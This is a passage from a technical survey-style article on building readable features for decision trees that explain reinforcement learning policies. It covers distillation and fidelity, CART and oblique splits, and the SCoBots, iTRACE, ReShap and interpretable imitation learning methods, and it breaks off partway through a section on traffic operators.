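# Interpretable feature construction for tree-based explanations of reinforcement learning policies

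## Policies, decision trees and the problem with raw state variables

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents store what they have learned in a neural network, whose weights give a person little idea of why the agent acts as it does. One common remedy is to express the agent's behaviour as a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Whether a person can follow the tree depends a good deal on what the tests measure. Interpretable feature construction turns the simpler quantities that the environment supplies into ones a person would recognise, for use in these tests.

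### A car on a highway

One example is the simulated highway driving task in *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), where the road has three lanes and all traffic moves in the same direction. The state describes the situation at one moment, and here it consists of the positions and velocities of the four cars closest to the agent. At each time step the agent takes an action, such as braking or changing lane, then receives a reward and enters a new state. It gains reward for driving fast and safely and loses reward for crashing. The return is the total reward over one drive, or episode. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, but that makes no difference here. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high return.

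Farama Foundation's *Observations*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, gives a sample state, with x running along the road and y across it:

| Vehicle | speed along x | speed along y | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own car | 15.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| vehicle 1 | 12.0 | 0 | −10.0 | 4.0 |
| vehicle 2 | 13.5 | 0 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| last vehicle | 18.0 | 0.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

A small invented tree that ignores lanes first tests whether the gap to the next car ahead is under 20 metres. If it is not, the agent keeps its speed. If it is, the tree compares the two cars' speeds, and the agent brakes if its own car is faster. In the sample state, the next car ahead is vehicle 2, the gap is 8 metres, and the agent's speed of 15.0 exceeds vehicle 2's 13.5, so the path through the tree ends at "brake".

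Anyone who drives can follow that tree, but neither of its tests uses a number from the table. A tree limited to the table's columns can test whether the agent's own speed is above 14.5 or whether vehicle 2's speed is below 14, but it can't compare the two speeds in a single test.

### Trees that copy a policy and trees that are the policy

A decision tree can be the policy itself, in which case training adjusts its tests and actions until the return is high. Alternatively, the agent keeps its network, and a separate tree, called a surrogate tree, learns to choose the same actions. Training a simpler model on the actions of a more complex one is called distillation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) treats distillation as an ordinary classification problem, with the state as the input and the network's action as the correct label.

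The basic method is to run the network, record each state with the action taken there, and fit a tree to the record. But the network visits only some states, and a tree that errs slightly will soon reach states missing from the record. To address this, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, let the latest tree act, labelled the states it reached with the actions the network would have chosen, added these to the data and fitted a new tree. They did this for ten rounds of 10,000 steps each and kept the tree that performed best. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) still uses this group's procedure for its distillation step.

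The usual measure of a copy is fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate tree picks the same action as the original policy:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{held-out states in which tree and network agree}}{\text{all held-out states}}$$

High fidelity does not guarantee a high return. A copy can agree with the network in 99 states out of 100 and crash in the remaining one. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports Atari video game results in which fidelity and performance do not match. In MsPacman, a logistic regression surrogate with 82.9% fidelity played badly, while in RoadRunner, a surrogate tree with only 54.7% fidelity scored slightly above the network it copied. The RoadRunner tree may play decently, but it explains the network poorly because it picks a different action almost half the time.

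Decision trees are more often used as surrogates, which copy an existing policy, than as the policy itself. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted 17 that build surrogate trees and 10 in which the tree is the policy. By his account, four of those ten did not aim at interpretability. Surrogates are no longer the majority when rules, equations, programs and other readable forms are included, since 54 works learn a readable policy directly and 34 build surrogates.

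The argument for training the tree directly is that no information is lost in copying another model. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, point out that distillation optimises one model but presents the reader with another, and that researchers often grow very large trees to make the second match the first. They give 1,000 nodes for VIPER, a well-known distillation algorithm from 2018, against an average of about 50 for their own directly trained trees. Milani and colleagues concede that a surrogate explains the approximation and not the original policy. However, direct training does not help someone who already has a trained network and wants to know what it does. It also doesn't solve the problem of raw variables, because each test in Marton and colleagues' trees still compares one state variable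 with one number.

### How CART chooses its tests

The standard tree learner is CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. Bewley and Lawry (2021) describe in *TRIPLETREE* how it works on recorded behaviour. All the recorded states start in one node, the root. CART tries every feature and every threshold that would split these states into two groups, those below the threshold and the rest. It scores each split by how much purer the two groups are than the original node, keeps the best one, and repeats the search within each group. The tree stops growing at some limit, such as a maximum depth. A node with no further test is a leaf, and its action is the most common one among its states.

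"Purer" has an exact meaning. If a share $P(a)$ of the states in a node carries action $a$, the node's Gini impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2,$$

which is the chance that two states drawn at random from the node (the same one may come up twice) carry different actions. It is zero when all the actions agree. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, use a more general impurity that can charge more for some confusions between actions than for others, with Gini as the special case of equal charges. The score of a split that sends $m_L$ of the node's $m$ states left and $m_R$ right is the drop in impurity, weighted by group size:

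$$Q = G - \frac{m_L}{m}G_L - \frac{m_R}{m}G_R.$$

Suppose a node holds 100 states, 40 labelled "brake" and 60 labelled "keep speed". Its impurity is 1 − 0.16 − 0.36 = 0.48. One candidate test puts all 40 braking states and 10 of the others on the left, and the remaining 50 on the right. The left group then has impurity 0.32 and the right group zero, so the weighted average is 0.16 and the test's score is 0.48 − 0.16 = 0.32. CART computes this score for every candidate test and chooses the test with the highest.

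The procedure is greedy because it takes the best split at each node without looking ahead. Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg note in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* that it is easy to construct problems in which the best split at a node does not lead to the best tree. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data is NP-hard, which in practice means that no known method does it efficiently on large problems, so nearly everyone uses greedy search.

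A greedy learner also chooses only among the kinds of test it considers. CART normally uses axis-aligned splits, which compare one feature with a threshold. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and an axis-aligned split is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero. For $n$ recorded states with $d$ features, Murthy and colleagues count $n \cdot d$ distinct axis-aligned splits and up to $2^d\binom{n}{d}$ oblique ones. With 1,000 states and eight features, there are 8,000 axis-aligned splits and up to roughly 6 × 10²¹ oblique ones. CART can try every axis-aligned split, but a learner of oblique trees has to search by trial and adjustment and may miss the best split.

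### One slanted boundary

Having only axis-aligned splits is a drawback even when the policy is very simple. In a hypothetical example, not taken from a trained agent, a state consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, where $x_1$ is the agent's own speed and $x_2$ is the speed of the car ahead. States are uniformly distributed over the unit square. The policy is to brake if $x_1 > x_2$, so the boundary between braking and not braking is the diagonal of the square.

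A tree with axis-aligned splits can cut the square only along vertical and horizontal lines. Let it divide the square into $n$ vertical strips of equal width and make one horizontal cut in each, with "brake" below the cut and "keep speed" above it. That takes $2n$ leaves. Within a strip the diagonal climbs by $1/n$, and the best place for the cut is halfway up that climb. Two small triangles then lie on the wrong side, each with legs of length $1/(2n)$ and so an area of $1/(8n^2)$. The error is $1/(4n^2)$ per strip, and over all $n$ strips

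$$n \cdot \frac{1}{4n^2} = \frac{1}{4n}.$$

Halving the error doubles the number of leaves. An error of 1%, or a fidelity of 99%, needs $n = 25$ strips and therefore 50 leaves, while an error of 0.1% needs 500 leaves.

Besides being large, the 50-leaf tree does not contain the policy's rule, which is to brake when you are going faster than the car ahead. One path amounts to "if $x_1$ is between 0.48 and 0.52 and $x_2$ is below 0.50, brake". This is approximately correct, and the other 49 paths are much the same with different numbers. To find the rule, a reader would have to notice that the thresholds on the two variables rise together and then guess why.

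If we add a third column, $x_1 - x_2$, to the data, a single split on it at zero gives two leaves and no error. CART will choose this split because it lowers the impurity from 0.5 to zero. With only the two raw columns, the best first split cuts one axis in the middle, which lowers the impurity only to 0.375 and leaves a quarter of the states with the wrong action.

Murthy and colleagues illustrated the same staircase for classification problems in general. Kohler and colleagues found direct evidence for reinforcement learning in 2024, when they plotted the decision regions of a network trained to play Pong and saw both slanted and axis-parallel boundaries. They gave CART the difference between every pair of state variables as extra columns. On the Atari games they tried, no tree without those columns came close to the network's score, however many nodes they allowed. With the columns, trees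 of 64 nodes matched or beat the network on six of eight games. But even with the differences, no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the network on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot.

### Building the missing column

The extra column is a constructed feature, which is the result of applying operators to base features. A base feature is a quantity read directly from the state, such as the agent's own speed. An operator is a function that turns one or more features or objects into a new one. Bewley and colleagues worked in a traffic simulator and used hand-coded controllers in place of learned agents. Their operators include one that finds the next vehicle in front, one that reads a vehicle's speed and one that subtracts. Combining these operators gives "my speed minus the speed of the car ahead". In the sample state above, the value is 15.0 − 13.5 = 1.5 metres per second, so the agent is closing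 in on the car ahead.

For a plain difference between two variables, an oblique split with weights 1 and −1 is equivalent to an axis-aligned split on a constructed feature. But an oblique tree learner can choose any weights, and a test such as "0.31 times my speed minus 0.87 times my position exceeds 0.12" may fit the network closely without corresponding to anything a driver would name. Operators can also compute features that no weighted sum of fixed columns can. For example, finding the speed of the car ahead requires comparing positions and then choosing whose speed to read, and which car is ahead changes as cars overtake one another.

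Of the 17 works on surrogate trees in Saulières's survey, seven put linear functions of the state variables in the nodes, and four replaced the raw variables with more readable ones, such as objects picked out of an image. Research on oblique surrogates continues. *ORCAID* (2026), for example, fits them to agents with continuous actions. Which variables count as raw depends partly on how the environment is configured. The Farama Foundation's simulator can report other cars' positions and speeds with the agent's own already subtracted.

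A tree can be hard to read even when its features are easy to understand. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes surrogate trees that most often test the distance to the nearest target, the number of communication links and the distance to the boundary. These features are simple, but at a depth of 15 each tree has about 1,801 leaves. A person can trace one decision through a tree of this size but would struggle to understand the whole policy.

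One response is to build even richer features. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a tree for a three-lane highway with a test that compares the remaining distance with the distance the car needs to slow to the speed of the vehicle in front. The tree is still large because of special cases in which the car can change lane and then brake in time. Another purpose-built test for those cases would make the tree drastically smaller, but designing it would require more detailed knowledge of the domain. The reader would also still have to understand the special cases, which would move from the branches into the definition of the test. Murthy and colleagues gave the same warning about oblique trees, which may have fewer leaves yet hold more information because each test is more complex. The feature "my speed minus the speed of the car ahead" is clearly worthwhile, because it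 replaces 50 leaves with one subtraction that every driver already understands. Most candidates are less clear-cut, and it remains an open question when moving complexity from the tree into its features helps the reader.

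## Choosing the base features and the operators

Before an algorithm can search for useful features, someone has to choose the base features to read from the state and the operators that may combine them. A tree can only test quantities that these choices can express. For example, it can test the gap to the car ahead if the base features include vehicle positions and the operators include subtraction. A tree that uses a network's internal values as base features may copy the agent just as closely without helping the reader understand it.

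### What makes a feature readable

A readable feature has a name, a unit and a meaning that a person can check, and its definition nests only a few operators. An example is "gap to the car ahead, in metres". *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 106 machine learning papers from 2015 onwards that mention interpretable features. Only 30 gave a definition or a measure, even a brief one, and seven of those 30 roughly meant features that people had selected or engineered. Only one paper measured interpretability with a user study, in which 35 participants saw a feature's definition and formula and then had to calculate its value for new data.

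Zytek and colleagues propose ten properties, which they drew from five projects where they built or explained models for people such as social workers, clinicians and security analysts.

| Matters most to | Property | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| people who build the model | predictive | correlates with the quantity to predict | horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| | model-compatible | has a format that the model accepts | a category recoded as numbers |
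| | model-ready | has the final form that the model trains on | normalised horsepower |
| people who act on its output | readable | uses words or codes that the user knows | "horsepower", but not "x12" |
| | human-worded | uses the phrasing most natural to the user | "gender: male", but not "gender is male: true" |
| | understandable | refers to a real-world quantity that users can reason about | age, but perhaps not log(humidity) |
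| both | meaningful | gives users reason to believe that it bears on the outcome | horsepower, for a car's top speed |
| | abstract concept | combines several features into an idea that users have a word for | "participation" in an online course |
| | trackable | comes with a link to the raw data | mean heart rate, shown with the recording |
| | simulatable | lets the user recompute it from the raw data | total miles per year, but not "test grade over time" |

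Some properties imply others. For instance, a human-worded feature is always readable, and a simulatable one is always trackable. The reverse does not hold, since most people can read log(humidity) but have no intuitive sense of its values. Users can also understand a feature without understanding why it affects a prediction. One child welfare expert understood that two parents' dates of birth were missing from a record but could not imagine why this lowered the model's risk prediction.

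The ten properties partly support the simpler criteria. A name makes a feature readable, and a meaning that a person can check makes it simulatable. Units matter because, in Zytek and colleagues' experience, scaled features are almost never interpretable, so an explanation should convert them back to their original units. For example, a speed of 15 metres per second becomes 0.375 on a scale where 40 metres per second is 1, but drivers don't think of speed that way. On nesting, Zytek and colleagues do not count operators, but they generally call the result of a mathematical operation "understandable" only if people commonly use the concept.

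That exception matters because feature depth (the largest number of operators nested inside one another) is only a rough guide to how hard a feature is to understand. The time the agent needs to catch up with the car ahead has a depth of four, because computing it means finding the next vehicle, reading its position, subtracting to get the gap and dividing by the difference in speed. In the sample highway state, this time is 8 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.3 seconds, which any driver would understand. The product of two cars' positions has no intuitive meaning, even though its depth is only one if positions are base features.

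Depth also depends on which features the environment supplies. With the operators of Bewley and colleagues, "my speed minus the speed of the car ahead" has a depth of three, because the tree builder must find the car, read its speed and subtract. If the environment already supplies the speed of the car ahead, the same feature has a depth of one. So depth is useful for comparing features within one set-up, but poor for comparing different studies.

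More construction does not always make a feature easier to read. In the projects Zytek and colleagues describe, the security analysts preferred raw network logs to features computed from them, and the clinicians found some aggregated features harder to interpret than the original signals. All five projects involved predictions from data, not reinforcement learning agents, and the lessons come more from project experience than from controlled comparisons. Even so, they suggest that a sensible default is to leave raw variables people already know unchanged unless the tree clearly needs something else.

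### Operators that accept only certain inputs

A typed operator accepts and returns only specified kinds of values. For example, a speed operator takes a vehicle and returns its speed. Another operator takes a vehicle and returns the next vehicle ahead. Its output can go into the speed operator, or back into the same operator to find the second vehicle ahead. Typed subtraction takes two quantities of the same kind.

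Suppose the base features are four positions and four speeds. Without types, subtraction can combine any two of the eight. Reversing a pair only changes the sign, so there are

$$\binom{8}{2} = 28$$

unordered pairs. With types, both inputs must be positions or both must be speeds, which leaves

$$\binom{4}{2} + \binom{4}{2} = 12.$$

Each of the 12 describes either a gap or a relative speed. The other 16 mix a position with a speed, so their values depend on the choice of units, and a threshold on them describes nothing about traffic. For example, a position of 20 metres minus a speed of 15 metres per second gives 5, but writing the same speed as 54 kilometres per hour gives −34.

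Types rule out more pairs as depth increases. If a second round of subtraction uses the base features and all the first-round differences, there are 630 possible pairs without types and 90 with them.

Requiring matching units does not rule out every bad combination. The highway example has 16 columns if four vehicles each have a position and a speed both along and across the road. Untyped subtraction gives 120 pairs. Requiring the same unit cuts this to 56, but many of those subtract a distance along the road from a distance across it. A type that also records the direction leaves 24. Types can also be too strict. Dividing a length by a speed gives the time to catch up with a car, so the designer has to permit that combination and declare that the result is a time. Types also don't show whether a feature is relevant. The difference in speed between two cars far behind the agent has a clear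 meaning but is probably useless, so a person or an algorithm still has to select among the remaining features.

### From images to objects and relations

The highway simulator supplies named features, but an agent that plays Atari games usually gets only pixels. A reader learns nothing from a test on one pixel's brightness. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, go from pixels to a decision tree in four steps. They call their agents SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents, because all the information an agent acts on must first pass through layers of quantities that people understand.

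1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects. Each object has a class (such as ball or player), a position now and one step earlier, a height, a width, a colour and sometimes an orientation.
2. A fixed set of relational functions computes further quantities. The set includes the straight-line distance between two objects, their distance along each axis, an object's speed and velocity, the point midway between two objects, and the name of an object's colour.
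3. A small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units learns by reinforcement learning which action to take, given these quantities. Each agent trains on 20 million frames.
4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

The object properties are base features and the relational functions are operators. The operators have a simple form of typing, since each takes a fixed number of objects (one for colour, two for distance). Pong has three moving objects (the player's paddle, the enemy's paddle and the ball), which form three pairs, so distance along each axis already gives six constructed features. Step 3 is needed because networks are easier to train than trees. Once the tree has replaced the network, a person can trace a decision from the action back to the objects. In one state of the game Skiing, the tree steers right because the horizontal distance between the player and the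 left flag exceeds 15 pixels, which anyone can check on the screen.

Users can also remove features they consider irrelevant, as Delfosse and colleagues did for a second set of agents, which they call guided. They dropped colours and straight-line distance in all nine games but kept distance along an axis in eight. In Pong, they also removed the enemy's paddle, which earlier agents had tracked instead of the ball. Some guided agents also received extra rewards. In Kangaroo, the reward encouraged the agent to climb towards its captive joey, and in Skiing, to head for the flags at speed.

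The scores are averages over three training runs. The pixel agent is a standard convolutional network trained for the same number of frames.

| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBot, all features | SCoBot, guided | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,126.7 | 5,080 | 5,043.3 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
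| Kangaroo | 790.0 | 2,776.6 | 4,050.0 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 837.3 | 1,055.3 | 2,411.3 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots at least match the pixel agents in every game. This is true, or nearly true, of the agents with all features, which are the fairer comparison because they had no extra rewards. But in Boxing the guided agent scored 69.0, against the pixel agent's 90.3.

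The results also call for caution because the pixel agents were weak opponents in some games. The same kind of network scored 13,296.7 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix on an older version of the games, where the simulator does not randomly repeat actions, but Delfosse and colleagues did not run SCoBots on that version. SCoBots also started with accurate object positions, which the pixel agents had to work out for themselves. It is also unclear whether the scores come from the trees. The main chart labels the guided SCoBots as tree policies, but the table of scores has no such label, and the appendix describes testing the best checkpoints saved during training, which would be networks. The results show that a modest list of objects and relations can hold enough information to play these nine games about as well as the pixel agents did, but they are weaker evidence that a readable tree can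 do so.

Delfosse and colleagues provide better evidence for constructed features with a test that removed the relational functions and left only the object properties. The tree-based agents got worse in six of the nine games, while the networks got noticeably worse only in Seaquest. A network's hidden layers can compute the distance between two positions, but a tree with axis-aligned splits can only approximate it with a series of threshold tests on single features. Kohler and colleagues had found the same thing when they added differences between state variables to CART's input, although the two groups share several members. Because Delfosse and colleagues removed all the relational functions at once, their test does not show which ones the trees needed.

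A long list of relations also slows training. With all features, training took 12 hours and 27 minutes on average, against 7 hours and 35 minutes for the guided agents and 10 hours and 47 minutes for the pixel agents. In Seaquest, a game with many objects, it took more than 25 hours. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to code that computes the relations one after another on a single processor, so better engineering would help.

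Objects and straight-line distances do not suit every game either. In MsPacman, a ghost can be ten pixels away but on the far side of a wall, so the route to it is much longer than the straight-line distance. Delfosse and colleagues left mazes to future work and suggested adding path-finding methods. This would amount to a new operator that returns the length of the route between two objects.

### When the object data is wrong

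The object positions in these experiments came from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the game's memory almost without error. Outside a simulator, a vision system would have to find the objects and would make mistakes. To imitate those mistakes, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects 5% of the time and added random errors to positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. Agents trained on the noisy data did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo.

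They ran this test only on networks, and there is reason to expect that trees would cope less well. If the errors in two positions are independent, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2 \text{ pixels}.$$

Velocity is also a difference between two positions, measured in two frames, so it has the same error of 4.2 pixels per step. The difference between two velocities uses four positions and has an error of 6 pixels per step. Each further subtraction adds noise, and a tree switches branches abruptly when a noisy value crosses a threshold. Features with few nested operators are therefore likely to be more robust as well as easier to read.

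Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with an extractor that learned to find objects without labelled examples. The extractor proposes boxes around objects and describes the contents of each one. A clustering step then sorts the objects into classes, and a tracker links them from one frame to the next. The rest follows the SCoBots design, except that the last step distils the network into a set of if-then rules that vote on the action, where Delfosse and colleagues used a tree. The best average scores, each over five episodes, were:

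| | Pong, true objects | Pong, learned objects | Boxing, true objects | Boxing, learned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 19.0 | 16.8 | 97.0 | 65.0 |
| Rules | 15.0 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 51.8 |

The learned extractor lowered the rules' score only slightly in Pong, but by over 40% in Boxing. These figures are the best of four configurations, and others did far worse. Grandien and colleagues trained no agent on Skiing, because the game needs extra techniques to link its late rewards to the actions that earned them, but they tested the extractor there. It found and correctly classified only about four objects in five and mistook many trees for the player. A test such as "the player is more than 15 pixels from the flag" would still be readable, but it would often be wrong because the object labelled "player" would be a tree.

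### Letting a vision-language model name the features

In SCoBots, people decide which object properties and relations to compute. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces iTRACE, which uses vision-language models for much of this work. These models take images and text as input. Its developers tested iTRACE on Atari Skiing, highway-env, and a grid world in which the agent must walk to a red ball.

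In iTRACE, GPT-4o first received a short description of the environment and some sample images. It listed the features an agent would need for its next decision and marked those that required more than one frame, such as speed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote code to measure these features. Because such models often misjudge where things are in an image, the code used the output of Segment Anything, which divides an image into regions, rather than relying on raw pixels alone. This code was far too slow for reinforcement learning, so the developers trained a small network on 7,000 images to reproduce its output. Finally, they trained a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning, with the measured features as input. Each internal node tests one feature, and the leaves hold short weighted sums that determine the probability of each action.

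The feature lists look sensible. The highway list has eleven features. Three describe the agent's own position and speed, two record whether there is a lane on either side, and six give the positions and speeds of the vehicle ahead in the same lane and of one vehicle in each neighbouring lane. "Vehicle ahead in the same lane" is already a constructed feature, because the code must apply an operator that compares positions and picks a vehicle before it can measure anything.

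Good base features do not remove the need for operators. The Skiing list, for example, contains the skier's horizontal position and the positions of the next gate's two poles, but no difference between them. A SCoBots tree could test the distance from the skier to a pole in a single node, while an iTRACE node can test only the position of one or the other. The weighted sums in the leaves can make up for this, but then the most important comparison in the game is in a formula at the bottom of the tree.

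*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* mostly measures how well the small network reproduces the code. In the grid world, the network agreed with the code on at least 97% of images for each yes-or-no feature. For most continuous features, the mean squared error was below 0.005. The largest error by far was 1.153, in the highway environment. Judging by the order of the feature list, this was the error for the position of the vehicle ahead in the same lane, which a driver needs most when deciding whether to brake. The errors for the vehicles in neighbouring lanes were about 0.02 and 0.03.

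All of these figures take the output of the generated code as the truth. If the code mistakes a bush for the skier, a network that makes the same mistake gets full marks. There is some reason to worry about the code. Its developers asked for 50 versions per environment, discarded those that crashed or always returned the same values, and kept the version whose output the largest number of other versions matched:

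| Environment | Crashed | Constant output | Share in the winning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 8% | 0% | 72% |
| Grid world | 8% | 74% | 4% |
| Highway | 0% | 90% | 4% |

For Skiing, 36 versions agreed, which is decent evidence that the code does what it should, but a share of 4% means that only two of 50 agreed, which is hardly evidence at all. The developers attribute the low figures mainly to inconsistent scaling of relative distances, which would be harmless, but they did not check the code against true positions. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may well write more reliable code.

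The trained trees earned more reward than ordinary networks with the same features and nearly as much as a network that worked from pixels. iTRACE's developers relied on an earlier human study of similar trees rather than testing whether people understood these ones. They also claim that the method carries over to unseen environments, but a person had to adapt the code for features that need several frames.

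### Trees that split on unnamed features

Another way to handle images is to compress them with a network and give the tree the output. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) do this for two Atari games in *ReShap*, using a convolutional network that turns each stack of four frames into 16 numbers. They run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, record the 16 numbers and the action at every step, and fit a surrogate tree to the record. They also describe the agent's behaviour with Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each input contributes to a decision, but they don't use these values to fit the tree.

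They apply the same method to LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. This environment supplies eight physical variables, including position, velocity and angle, so no compression is necessary. The two resulting trees make a neat comparison, because the learner is the same and only the features differ. Below is one path from each tree, for agents trained with the same algorithm:

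| | MsPacman | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| First test | F13 is above 0.81 | vertical velocity is at most −0.05 |
| Second test | F7 is at most 1.97 | angular velocity is at most 0.02 |
| Third test | F11 is at most 20.08 | vertical velocity is at most −0.1 |
| Action | number 7 | fire the main engine |

Under the rule in the LunarLander path, a craft that is falling and not turning much to one side should fire its main engine to slow down. The numbers have no units, but the rule makes sense to a reader. Nobody can judge whether the MsPacman path makes sense, because F13 might reflect a nearby ghost, the number of pellets left or some unnamed blend of the two. A person can follow the tests one by one, as Qian and colleagues asked 50 participants to do, without learning whether the action depends on a ghost.

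Adding an explanation in words doesn't help. Qian and colleagues gave the MsPacman path to a language model and asked for a reason that a person could understand. The answer was that the agent took action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 were below theirs. Without information about what the features meant, the model could only restate the tests as a sentence. The Shapley values have the same limitation, since they can rank F13 as important but can't show what it represents.

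The codes also change meaning from one study to the next because each network develops its own 16 features, so what a reader learns about one set does not apply to another. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, the MsPacman tree starts by testing whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. The 16 numbers there run into the thousands, while those in the later tree's example are below 12.

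A tree can copy an agent accurately even when its features have no names. The MsPacman trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the three agents they copied. The third agent took only one action, so copying it is not evidence of accuracy. The LunarLander trees kept between 45.6% and 81.8% of their agents' returns. The 16 numbers probably suit a tree because the network has already done the difficult processing needed to compute them, which is also why the tree explains so little. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their features lack clear meanings and plan to use vision-language models to supply them. The LunarLander trees are not fully readable either, because the printed versions stop at three levels, while the scores come from the full trees.

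### How much of the designer's view gets in

When a designer chooses the operators by hand, the explanation may reflect how the designer thinks more than what the network does. If the designer supplies "distance", "speed" and "next vehicle ahead", the tree will describe the agent in those terms even if the agent responds to something else.

This problem arose in practice with the guided SCoBots. For Boxing, Delfosse and colleagues removed previous positions, speed and velocity, so the guided agent had no direct information about movement. It scored 69.0, compared with 97.1 for the agent with all features. When Grandien and colleagues used true object positions, removing features also lowered their two-layer network's score in Boxing, from 93.0 to 78.8, but raised it in Pong, from 17.4 to 19.0. The experts chose features well for Pong but poorly for Boxing, and the difference was apparent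 only from the scores.

When feature construction is automated, much of the designer's view moves into the prompt. iTRACE's prompt included instructions to split positions and speeds into horizontal and vertical parts, to ignore distant objects, and usually to represent obstacles by the closest one. The designer of the highway features might have written the same rules by hand. ReShap's 16 numbers avoid human categories, but no one can state what they mean.

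The best reply to the objection is that operators assume less than finished features do. A designer who writes down "my speed minus the speed of the car ahead" has already decided what the agent responds to. Supplying "next vehicle ahead", "speed" and "subtract" instead makes that feature possible, along with others such as the speed of the car after next and the difference in speed between the two cars in front. The algorithm can then use the agent's recorded behaviour to choose among them. This reply is partly convincing, but its strength depends on how the designer picked the operators. Bewley and colleagues chose their eight traffic operators so that these could generate the six features used in one of the hand-coded controllers they were copying, and nobody can do that for a trained network whose features are unknown.

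If the tree's fidelity stays low however large the tree grows, the base features and operators may be missing something the agent uses, such as the length of a route through a maze. High fidelity is less informative, because a feature that is correlated with the one the agent uses can fit the agent's recorded behavior equally well.

This is a reason to include many operators and to use types to exclude meaningless expressions. But a large set also makes the later steps harder. When Grandien and colleagues gave their two-layer Pong network all the relations, it scored 17.4, and the rules distilled from it scored 4.8. With fewer features, the network scored 19.0 and its rules 15.0.

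## Generating every feature up to a size limit and letting the tree select

The simplest way to construct features is to build every combination the operators allow, up to a size limit, and give them all to the tree learner. CART examines every feature whenever it chooses a split, so it selects features as it grows the tree. Bewley and colleagues call this approach interpretable imitation learning, and their 2020 traffic experiment covers every step from the operators to the finished tree.

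### One objective with two unknowns

Bewley and colleagues take the position of an observer who sees the state and the agent's action at each of $N$ time steps but cannot look inside the agent. They assume that the agent first turns the state $s_t$ into an intermediate description, $x_t = \phi(s_t)$, and then picks its action from that description, $a_t = \pi(x_t)$. For a driver, $\phi$ might turn a table of positions and speeds into one gap and one relative speed, and $\pi$ might be a braking rule that uses those two numbers. The observer looks for readable substitutes, $\phi'$ and $\pi'$, that reproduce the recorded actions as closely as possible:

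$$\underset{\phi' \in \Phi,\ \pi' \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi'(\phi'(s_t)),\, a_t\big)$$

Here $\ell(a, a')$ is the penalty for predicting action $a$ when the agent took $a'$. $\Phi$ contains the permitted representations, each a list of features built from the chosen operators with depth at most $r$. $\Pi$ contains decision trees. Only the restrictions to $\Phi$ and $\Pi$ make the copy interpretable, because the sum measures only how well it matches the agent. A tree with ten thousand leaves is still a valid solution, so something else must limit the tree's size.

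Solving for both functions at once is hard, since the value of a feature depends on the tree that uses it and the best tree depends on the features available. But the depth limit makes the list of possible features finite, so Bewley and colleagues can approximate the solution in five steps:

1. Choose the operators and the depth limit $r$. Together they determine the full list of valid features, $\phi_{\text{all}}$.
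2. Compute every feature for every recorded state, and store the values in a row with the action taken there.
3. Grow a tree on these rows with a slightly modified version of CART until every leaf contains only one action.
4. Prune this large tree back in stages, which gives a sequence of ever smaller trees that ends with the root alone.
5. Pick one tree from the sequence as $\pi'$. The features that it tests at least once make up $\phi'$.

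The representation therefore comes out last.

### Eight operators and two features built by hand

The traffic simulator has vehicles on a track with junctions. These are the eight operators:

| Operator | Takes | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| pos | a vehicle or a junction | its position |
| speed | a vehicle | its speed |
| fj | a vehicle | the next junction in front of it |
| fa | a vehicle or a junction | the next vehicle in front of it |
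| ba | a vehicle or a junction | the next vehicle behind it |
| twin | a junction | the junction's other position on the track |
| sep | two positions | the separation between them |
| sub | two speeds or two separations | the difference between them |

The distance from vehicle $i$ to its next junction has a depth of three. The operator fj finds the junction, pos reads its position, and sep measures how far that is from the vehicle's own position:

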